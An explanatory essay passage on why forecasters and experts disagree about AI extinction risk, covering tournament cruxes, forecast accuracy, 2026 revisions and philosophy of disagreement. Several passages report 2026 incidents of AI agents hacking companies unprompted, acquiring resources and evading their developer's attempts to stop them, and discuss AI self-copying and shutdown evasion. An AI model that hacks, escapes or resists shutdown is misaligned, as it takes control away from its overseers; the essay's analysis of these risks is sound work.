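The question most likely to bring the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". It was the best such question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents. But a typical pair's estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart, and the answer was expected to narrow that gap by only about one point.

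Most of that expected convergence came from the possibility that the answer would be no, which would make the concerned participants a little less worried because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. The median sceptic would react far more strongly to a yes, raising their estimate tenfold, but gave that answer only a 1% chance.

### Whether the best crux has been met

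No evaluator appears to have published the required conclusion by early December 2026, and the question stays open until the end of 2030. The break-ins of 2026 count towards parts of it, because the agents acquired resources and internet access. But the question requires agents to keep running and spreading while their developer tries to stop them, which is harder than breaking into another company.

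If an evaluator reached that conclusion, the median sceptic's forecast would rise to 1% and the median concerned participant's would stay at 25%. Their odds would then differ by a factor of 33 instead of 330, but the gap in percentage points would hardly change.

The break-ins come closer to settling the question of whether developers will try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems after it seeks power even once. The system must have cost at least $10 million to develop. Hacking without being told to and getting around attempts to restrict it both count as seeking power. If OpenAI's efforts to stop its escaped agents count as disabling a system, the answer is already yes. Going by their 2023 answers, the median concerned participant should then be at 30% and the median sceptic at 0.2%. Sceptics would have doubled their estimate, but the gap between the two groups in percentage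 points would have grown.

The question about mathematics also looks settled, since AI has solved hundreds of open problems, including some of the most famous. The sceptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned group did. Neither group expected it to matter much, and the concerned group said it would, if anything, leave them slightly less worried.

### Closer over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a much longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall below four out of ten in people's average rating of their own lives.

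| When AI causes at least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because medians need not add up.)

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups agree much more about the long run, and that the concerned participants mostly expect bad outcomes this century while the sceptics spread the risk over the next 1,000 years. But widening the definition of a bad outcome narrowed the gap more than extending the period did. The concerned group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of bad outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high, and extending the period to 1,000 years reduced this to 1.3 times.

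The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about extinction, especially extinction that no human intends. The two sides' median forecasts were 12% and 0.02% for AI deliberately killing everyone by 2100, but 0.5% and 0.03% for people using AI to do it.

Both groups expected powerful AI. The median concerned participant gave an 88% chance, and the median sceptic a 90% chance, that AI would outperform people this century in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, the median sceptic said 2450, and three sceptics said never. The sceptics thought that the last few per cent of tasks, the slow progress of robots and people's reluctance to use such systems could delay this for centuries.

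Rosenberg and colleagues trace the rest of the gap to disagreements about how long AI will take to far surpass people at everything relevant, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult for them, and how well society would respond to the danger.

They found a difference in outlook behind these disagreements. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader of the summary thought this might come from their position rather than a general taste for theory, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another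 noted that nobody had checked whether the concerned participants trust such arguments on other subjects. If they don't, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold.

### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

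Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
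| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Experts had expected this in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035.

These results favour the experts' view of AI progress. The olympiad result was almost four times as likely on their forecast as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this assumes the results were independent. All four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the true ratio is probably much closer to four than to 65.

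Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, partly because experts were less accurate about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. Experts also expected faster change in AI than superforecasters did, but that made their AI forecasts more accurate.

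Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, so these rules were hard to beat. Superforecasters' records are still a reason to take them seriously, but these results give no reason to prefer them to specialists.

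### Accuracy and estimates of risk

The institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their various estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-range accuracy therefore gave no useful evidence about which long-term estimates to trust.

For now, neither side can use the tournament's results to argue that the more accurate forecasters agree with it. We also can't conclude from them that forecasting skill is useless for judging AI risk, because few of the 38 questions were about AI and the groups' scores were so similar that there was little difference in skill to compare.

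The institute expects more evidence in 2030, when the next set of questions can be answered. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. Most of the 2023 cruxes will also have answers by then. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much to trust a group's forecasts about 2100 if it turns out to be right about 2030.

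Superforecasters underestimated AI, but that doesn't necessarily mean they underestimated the danger. A person's estimate of the danger depends both on how likely they think powerful AI is and on how likely they think it is to cause a catastrophe. The sceptics in the 2023 project had already given powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100. If they became certain of it and changed nothing else, their estimate of the risk would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

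Faster AI progress than the sceptics expected could matter more because of what they think happens afterwards. They placed most of their risk after 2100 because they expected AI to take centuries to become the dominant force. If it took decades instead, some of that risk would move into this century. Their estimate for the wider set of bad outcomes before 2100 could then rise from 7.6% towards the 30% they gave for the whole millennium. Faster progress also leaves less time to prepare, which is why the experts on the institute's 2026 panel gave much higher estimates when they assumed it.

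Participants even disagreed about whether very fast progress should make them more or less worried. When the organisers asked about a year of world economic growth above 15% before 2070, ten of the 22 said it would make them more worried, eight said less, and four said neither. Some thought that AI useful enough to produce such growth would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Others thought that people would get that much use out of AI only if they had learned to control it.

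### Changes of mind in 2026

Many people revised their views in November 2026, mostly about how soon superintelligence would arrive. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave one of the fullest explanations in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now thinks AI is at most a couple of years from matching the best human AI researchers, and expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

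Patel had two main reasons. The first was that AI was already speeding up AI research. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because the company was using AI. The second was that in about three years AI had gone from adding numbers unreliably to solving, in 88 hours, the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Patel thinks AI research suits the same kind of persistent search, because researchers can measure whether a new method works even if they don't understand why.

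One critic objected that the hard part is choosing measurements that an AI can't game. Patel (2026) replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* with examples of measurements that researchers already have, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. The exchange was about how fast AI could improve, so a person could accept all of Patel's case and still expect superintelligence to be safe.

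The same evidence persuaded Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, much less. Two weeks later he debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gave a 10 to 20% chance that, within three years, AI research would feed on itself and compress about ten years of progress into months. Kokotajlo put this above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was still 2040, because he didn't think the evidence was strong enough to be more confident in a sudden acceleration. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that even a chance as low as Erdil's required a serious plan.

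Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was surprised that METR's findings had changed so many people's views, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already been describing the same acceleration. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that forecasts should move earlier but thought some people were overreacting. He also warned against confusing different dates, such as when AI takes over AI research, when people can no longer change the outcome, and when everyone is dead. Kokotajlo drew a similar distinction when Patel introduced him as someone who thought AI would probably kill everybody within a few years. He said he expected people to lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years unless companies slowed down a lot, but he did not think everyone would probably be dead by then.

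*On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano saw a meaningful risk of AI taking over within six to twelve months, and a 50% chance of disaster if developers pressed ahead as fast as they could. In 2023, he put the chance of AI takeover at 22% with the precautions he expected, and at about 50% without any. The conditions for the two 50% figures are not identical, so his view of the danger may have changed somewhat, but the clearest change is in how soon he expects it.

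News about how fast AI is advancing should change estimates for near dates much more than estimates for distant ones. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2100, and thinks it would have a one-in-ten chance of ending human control soon after it arrived. The risk is then about 1% by 2030 and 9% by 2100. If the mathematical results of 2026 lead this person to raise the chances of superintelligence to 50% and 95%, the risk by 2030 rises to 5%, but the risk by 2100 rises only to 9.5%. For the long-run figure to change more, they would have to think superintelligence was more dangerous, perhaps because it would arrive before anyone was ready.

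The break-ins are the main new evidence about whether AI systems will behave dangerously, and people disagree about how to interpret them. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about two questions that progress in mathematics can't help answer: how AI systems would treat people they greatly outnumbered and outthought, and how much it matters that today's systems mostly seem nice.

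## Why informed people stay confident, and whether disagreement should move them

People who disagree about AI risk often suspect that the other side hasn't read enough about it. The sceptical forecasters of 2023 read a great deal and hardly changed their forecasts, but there were only 11 of them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked a larger group, all AI specialists, how well they knew the main ideas of AI safety and what they thought of the danger.

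### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students and the members of a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from that fellowship. In all, 111 people took part, a response rate of about 10%.

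One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that staying switched on and gaining resources would help an AI achieve almost any goal. While 21% knew it well or fairly well, 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew it better were less likely to agree that others overstate the catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this idea, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

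Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But concern could also lead to familiarity, because worried people seek out the research and few people learn the terminology of a danger they find absurd. A person's job could also explain both their familiarity and their level of concern. There were probably only seven safety researchers in the survey, since each of their average answers is a multiple of one-seventh, but they differed so much from everyone else that they could account for most of the correlation. If they rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than other respondents did on the five-point scale, that alone would produce a correlation between −0.15 and −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's views.

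As part of the survey, Field also ran an experiment in which each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages. The passages ranged from a sober explanation by the AI researcher Stuart Russell to a dramatic scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and one was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects. Only 87 people reached this part, about 22 per passage, so Field could have missed a modest effect, and a few minutes' reading is very different from knowing a subject. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that sceptics would be persuaded just by hearing the argument.

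The answers fell into two clusters, which may help explain why. Some people see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that it won't have goals of its own, that people can switch it off, and that the warnings are exaggerated. Others see future AI as an agent that people may be unable to control, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Each belief in a cluster makes the others more plausible, so someone who loses an argument about off switches still has several reasons to hold their original view.

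### Which arguments people find

Someone who reads everything can still get a distorted picture if one side has searched harder for arguments. Nuño Sempere, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, thinks this has happened with AI. He writes that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments for danger, and that no community has put the same effort into arguments against it. People whose first reaction is that the risk can't be more than one in a million usually move on to something else.

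Sempere quotes a fellow forecaster's comparison with Christian apologists. Far more people work full-time defending Christianity than attacking it, so the defenders have an answer ready for every common objection, and even a fair-minded newcomer may conclude that they have the better case. The forecaster adds that this doesn't make a view wrong, since defenders of evolution compiled similar answers to creationists' arguments. But having more answers than one's opponents is weak evidence of being right.

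Suppose there are ten good arguments for danger and ten against, and each independently doubles or halves the odds. Together they leave the odds unchanged. But if people have found eight of the arguments for danger and only three of those against, a reader who starts at 10% and weighs all eleven correctly will multiply the odds by 32 and end at 78%.

Conversations can mislead in the same way. According to Sempere, some people who worry about AI say that every newcomer has a different reason for dismissing the danger, and that they can persuade each one individually. Someone who has persuaded fifty newcomers this way may feel very sure without ever having had to answer all fifty objections at once.

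But a decisive argument is less likely to remain undiscovered the longer people have searched for one, and capable people have argued against the case for doom for many years. Sempere puts the chance of doom at about 10%. He uses his argument to dispute estimates of 70 or 80%, and doesn't think it makes the danger negligible.

He is also suspicious because people often become more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many people who worry about AI live. Leaving their usual surroundings makes people more likely to accept all sorts of beliefs, true or false. But in most places, anyone who says that machines may kill everybody risks sounding like a crank, so a move to California could relieve one social pressure while adding another.

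### Money, careers and comfort

Financial interests most obviously favour low estimates. An engineer who decides that the danger is remote can carry on as before, without having to resign, try to change the company or live with the thought that their work may help end human control. Field's industry respondents agreed most that people overstate the catastrophic risks, averaging 3.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. But there were only about 14 of them, and they may be sceptical because they see AI systems fail every day. Safety researchers also have careers at stake, since they would have much less to do if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

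Exaggerating the risk can also be profitable, because a product that might destroy the world sounds powerful. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. Ben Green (2026) replied to such suspicions in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, which announced a letter from 42 mathematicians to the society's president. He wrote that mathematicians could see for themselves how worrying the speed of AI development was. Terence Tao, who published the announcement on his blog, supported the letter but wasn't eligible to sign it because he had collaborated with the AI industry. Excluding such collaborators removes one motive for exaggeration, but it doesn't make the signatories experts on what a very capable AI would do. Mathematicians also have their own reasons to dislike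 how quickly AI is learning to do their work.

Anyone can find a motive for an opinion they dislike. Finding one doesn't show that the opinion is false, but it can make the two sides stop listening. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander (2026) describes challenging Pinker, a psychologist who doubts the danger, to a public debate. Pinker thought live debates were confrontational and did little to help people find the truth, so he set out his arguments in an open letter. Alexander agreed about debates, but told Pinker that his public writing on AI had been "dishonorable".

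Some people hold opinions they would rather not hold. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, said in 2023 that he had been asking people to convince him not to worry, because he would be much happier, but nobody had managed it. He put the chance of catastrophe at around 20%. His statement appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection on If Anyone Builds It, the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

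### Gowers and the layers of argument

Whereas Bengio went looking for reassurance, the mathematician Timothy Gowers admits in his October essay that he avoided the subject because he didn't want to face the moral responsibilities that might follow from what he found. He asks whether, if he came to think that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. He had avoided the philosopher Peter Singer's book *Animal Liberation* for the same reason, after hearing that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian, and he never read it or stopped eating meat.

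Gowers thinks of the debate as a series of layers. The first contains the arguments people first think of, the second contains the usual replies, and the third contains the replies to those. His own main argument was from the first layer. He reasoned that an AI would have to want to kill us, and that it wasn't clear AI could want anything. (MIRI usually replies that Stockfish, a chess program, needs no feelings to play to win.) In January 2025 he spent three hours putting arguments like this to Yudkowsky in a recorded conversation. Nobody released the recording, and Gowers suspects this was because he had said little that would interest Yudkowsky.

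In the autumn of 2026 a colleague gave him a copy of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which he read within 24 hours and thought better than he had expected. He now accepts that there are answers to his old arguments, but he is still too uncertain to recommend any particular view of the risk. He asks only that people who dismiss it for first-layer reasons find responses to the existing counterarguments.

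That response is sensible, because a person who learns of a good reply to their objection should give up whatever confidence they drew from it, but need not adopt the other side's estimate. The reply may also face counterarguments of its own. A writer on the blog The Deep Dish knew the standard replies and sympathised with safety researchers who were tired of repeating them, but then came across counterarguments that the worried side had hardly addressed. The writer's P(doom) "dropped off a cliff" even as AI's abilities were growing very fast.

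### Can rational people agree to disagree?

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under two conditions, two rational people must assign the same probability to an event, even if they have seen different evidence. The first is that they started from the same prior and updated it correctly on their evidence. The second is that their current probabilities are common knowledge, which means that each knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

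The theorem works because a rational person's opinion reveals something about their evidence. In a paper that Econlib (2015) quotes, Tyler Cowen and the economist Robin Hanson call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

Suppose Ann and Ben both start with a 50% probability that AI is dangerous and then see independent pieces of evidence. Ann's is nine times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe, so she goes to 90%. Ben's is four times as likely if AI is safe, so he goes to 20%. When Ann announces her figure, Ben can work out how strong her evidence was without seeing it. He multiplies his odds of 1 to 4 by nine, which gives 9 to 4, or 69%. Ann makes the same calculation from Ben's figure and also gets 69%.

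People who argue about AI don't meet these conditions. They start from very different priors, and few of them think their opponents reason perfectly. Cowen and Hanson don't think this is much of an excuse. They argue that people typically keep disagreeing because each person assumes they reason better than others, an assumption they would criticise in anyone else. Someone who puts the probability at 99% and meets a well-informed person who puts it at 1% can say that they started from different priors, but then has to explain why their own prior was better.

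### Meeting in the middle or standing firm

Philosophers usually begin with easier cases. In one by David Christensen, two friends leaving a restaurant each work out their equal share of the bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and they have been right equally often in the past. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident and consider the two answers about equally likely. This is the conciliatory view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its defenders also argue by analogy that if two equally reliable thermometers give different readings, it makes no sense to trust one just because it is yours.

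Adam Elga defends the view by arguing that the alternative lets people conclude they are more reliable than others without any independent evidence. If the first friend always stuck to her own answer, then after ten disagreements she could reason that she had been right and her friend wrong every time, so she must be better at arithmetic, even though she had never checked an answer. To prevent this, conciliators say that people must judge an opponent's reliability without relying on the disputed reasoning.

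On the steadfast view, a person who has judged the evidence correctly can stay at or near their original opinion. Thomas Kelly's best argument for this view is that people who compromise can end up ignoring the evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, but two people misread it and estimate 70% and 90%. If splitting the difference were enough to make them reasonable, they could reasonably believe 80%. Kelly accepts in his later work that disagreement is some evidence of a mistake, but he wants people to weigh it together with the original evidence. Peter van Inwagen has suggested another defence, that a person may have an insight they can't communicate. An engineer who has trained language models for years might well have such an insight, but a colleague who disagrees might have one too.

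Kelly seems right that two people who have both misjudged the evidence can't reach a reasonable belief just by compromising. But his view is hard to apply, because people who have misjudged the evidence feel just as sure as people who have judged it well. The conciliatory view also has a problem. Philosophers disagree about it, so by their own view its supporters should apparently be less confident in it.

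The right response to disagreement may also depend on how the opinion will be used. Science benefits when some researchers keep working on an unpopular theory, because otherwise nobody would find out whether it was right. A researcher at MIRI could reasonably spend a career working from MIRI's model, and a government writing a law could reasonably give that model only partial weight.

### Who counts as a peer

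On the conciliatory view, people should compromise with their peers, meaning people who are about as well informed and about as good at judging the question. The friends in the restaurant can tell they are peers from their record with earlier bills. No such record exists for human extinction, and the short-range forecasts scored so far have not shown either side to be better.

Qualifications don't help much in deciding whom to believe. Of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, two are worried and one is dismissive. The safety researchers in Field's survey knew more than the other participants about AI safety but slightly less about machine learning, so each group could say the other lacked the knowledge that mattered. A person can also be an expert on only part of what they say. Marcus thought Jacob Coxon was well placed to describe what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic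 believe, but lacked the expertise to support some of the other claims Coxon made.

Disagreement can move people only so far if they dismiss others as unreasonable because of their estimates. The collection of statements on the book's website quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2023 put the chance of doom at 70% and thought people below about 20% were "being very unreasonable". If he compromised only with people he considered reasonable, he could never end up below about 20%. A sceptic who ignored everyone above 1% could likewise never end up above 1%.

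Elga thinks that people in the most heated disputes often don't have to treat each other as peers. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions, so each already has reasons to distrust the other's judgement on the subject. MIRI and its critics are in much the same position, since they also disagree about evolution, multiplying probabilities and what the break-ins mean. Elga's point describes how such people behave, but by his reasoning they don't have to compromise on the questions where they disagree most. An onlooker with no settled opinion on the related questions can't use his reasoning, and has to give both sides some weight.

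### Hinton's two numbers

Geoffrey Hinton is one of the few people who openly adjust their estimate for disagreement. If Anyone Builds It reports that in 2024 he said he thought the risk was "more than 50 percent". He usually tells the public 10 to 20%, and has explained that this figure takes into account the opinions of other people he knows, many of whom think the risk is lower.

Hinton is conceding a lot to other people's opinions. If his own figure is 50% and everyone else's is 5%, the median for AI researchers in most versions of the survey question, then a weighted average of 15% gives his own opinion a weight of only about 22%, even though he helped to invent the technology.

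If Hinton had published only his adjusted figure, it would have misled anyone who tried to combine opinions. A reader who averaged his 15% with the others' 5% would count the others' opinion twice and get 10%, whereas the average of the private figures is 27.5%. If everybody published only adjusted figures, the figures would be close together, and nobody could tell whether people had reached the same conclusion independently or were deferring to each other. Publishing both figures, as Hinton has done, avoids these problems.

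### Two ways to split the difference

People who agree to give each other equal weight still have to decide how to combine their estimates. If one says 90% and the other says 0.1%, the ordinary average is 45%. They could instead average the log-odds, which are the logarithms of the odds. This amounts to multiplying the two odds and taking the square root:

√(9 × 1/999) = 0.095

Odds of 0.095 to 1 are a probability of about 9%, a fifth of the ordinary average.

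| First person | Second person | Average of the probabilities | Average of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 9% |
| 90% | 0.0001% | 45% | 0.3% |
| 99.5% | 0.1% | 50% | 31% |
| 99.999% | 0.1% | 50% | 91% |

The ordinary average makes sense if you think one of the two people is right and have no idea which. Averaging the log-odds makes more sense if both have seen the same evidence and have misjudged its strength in opposite directions. Ann and Ben had separate evidence, so they could add it together. If the people at 90% and 0.1% had both started from 50% and seen independent evidence, adding it would give just under 1%. But most of the evidence about AI is public, so adding it up that way would count much of it twice.

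Averaging log-odds gives a lot of influence to anyone with an extreme figure, so it matters whether people mean those figures literally. In the 2024 interview, Hinton said Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident. The book's website corrects this, calling five nines "an insane degree of confidence". Yudkowsky himself gave a newspaper columnist a figure of 99.5%. Averaged with a sceptic's 0.1%, Hinton's version gives 91%, while the 99.5% figure gives 31%.

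The ordinary average has the opposite weakness. If one expert in ten says 90%, the average can't fall below 9%, however good the other nine experts' reasons for a lower estimate are. The ordinary average is still the better choice for a government that can't tell which experts are right.

### Counting copied opinions

Averages also depend on how many separate opinions there are to count. A hundred people who believe in doom because they read the same book are not a hundred independent judges. If the errors of any two people in a group of n have a correlation of r, averaging all their estimates removes only as much random error as averaging this number of independent ones:

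n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For 100 people and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is about two. Even with a correlation of 0.1 it is only about nine.

A borrowed opinion is still some evidence if the borrower checked the argument for it. Suppose careful readers accept 90% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones. Each time one of them independently checks an argument and accepts it, the odds that the argument is sound are multiplied by 1.5. Agreement from someone who would have sided with their friends whatever the argument was leaves the odds unchanged.

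In practice, people's own conclusions are hard to distinguish from views they picked up from others. Sempere would like to know what people conclude about the danger just from working with the most advanced AI, but many of these people have already heard the safety community's concerns. Others have presumably picked up their scepticism from colleagues. Gowers finds it hard to separate what he has read from what he worked out for himself.

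Lists of worried experts, like Palisade's videos, can't show how common the worry is. For example, everyone quoted in the collection on the book's website had signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

### Is the disagreement itself a warning?

Yudkowsky and Soares find the lack of agreement itself worrying. In "But experts don't all agree about the risks!", from *If Anyone Builds It*, they call it a sign that the field is technically immature. By contrast, they write, practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have said that a global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of catastrophe.

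Yudkowsky and Soares think a field's immaturity is usually a sign of safety, because physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building a bomb. But AI companies can make their systems more capable without understanding how they work. They compare this to physicists who keep arguing about the basics of their field while setting off larger and larger explosions. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that the disagreement proves their thesis, and they advise readers to judge the arguments for themselves.

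They are right that disagreement among experts is no comfort, and it is a good reason for caution if a mistake might be permanent. But it is very weak evidence that disaster is likely, because experts would also disagree about a remote or imaginary danger if nobody could test for it. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also uneven, because its scientists would have agreed about what a nuclear war would do, which is a different question from how likely one was. Most AI researchers could probably agree that a hostile superintelligence would be terrible, but they disagree about whether anybody will ever have to face one.

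Yudkowsky and Soares compare the current state of AI to alchemy. If the field is that immature, theories about what a superintelligence would want must be too, which is a reason to doubt Yudkowsky and Soares's own forecast. Not understanding a technology is a good reason to avoid risking lives with it, but it doesn't justify being 90% sure that the technology will cause a disaster.
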